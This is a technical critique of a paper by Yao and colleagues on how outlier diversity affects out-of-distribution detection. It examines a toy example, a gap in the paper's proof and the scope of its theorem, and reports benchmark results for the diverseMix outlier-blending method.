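Suppose known inputs lie between −2 and 2, the training outliers between 3 and 5, and other unknowns between −5 and −3. A rule that rejects only inputs above 2.5 is perfect in training, and so is a rule that also rejects inputs below −2.5. If a quarter of the test inputs lie between −5 and −3, the distribution-shift error is 25%. Adding training outliers from that range reduces the error to zero, because the one-sided rule is then no longer perfect in training. Adding outliers between 6 and 8 instead would also make the training set more diverse, but the error would stay at 25%. The theorem on diversity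 allows for this, since it guarantees only that adding new classes of outliers doesn't raise the bound.

The result assumes that every detector that is best on the larger outlier set is also best on the smaller set nested within it. This can fail if the family of detectors is too simple. With one-threshold rules, adding many outliers on the left can make it best to reject the left side and accept the right, so the detector misses the original outliers on the right.

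Yao and colleagues justify the assumption by considering networks flexible enough to approximate any function. Their proof has a gap, because such a family can approximate a perfect detector without containing one. A family this flexible also has a large complexity term, which may make the bound too loose to be informative.

Even if the assumption holds, the theorem compares only upper bounds, so the detector with the smaller upper bound can still make more errors. The larger set must also include the whole smaller set and contain no known classes. The theorem doesn't apply to the two outlier collections that Wang and colleagues compared, because neither contained the other.

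The experiments support a more limited claim, that the variety of outlier categories matters more than the number of images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Yao and colleagues found that performance fell significantly when they used fewer outlier categories but the same number of images, and changed little when they used fewer images but kept all thousand categories.

Their method, diverseMix, creates new outliers by blending pairs of existing ones. In the example on the line, blending outliers between 3 and 5 produces only values between 3 and 5. If the set also contains outliers on the left, blending 4 with −4 can produce 0, a typical known input. On CIFAR-100, diverseMix still reduced the average FPR95 to 8.5%, compared with 15.1% for the best competing method. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known data, the improvement over outlier exposure was smaller, from 56.6% to 53.1%.
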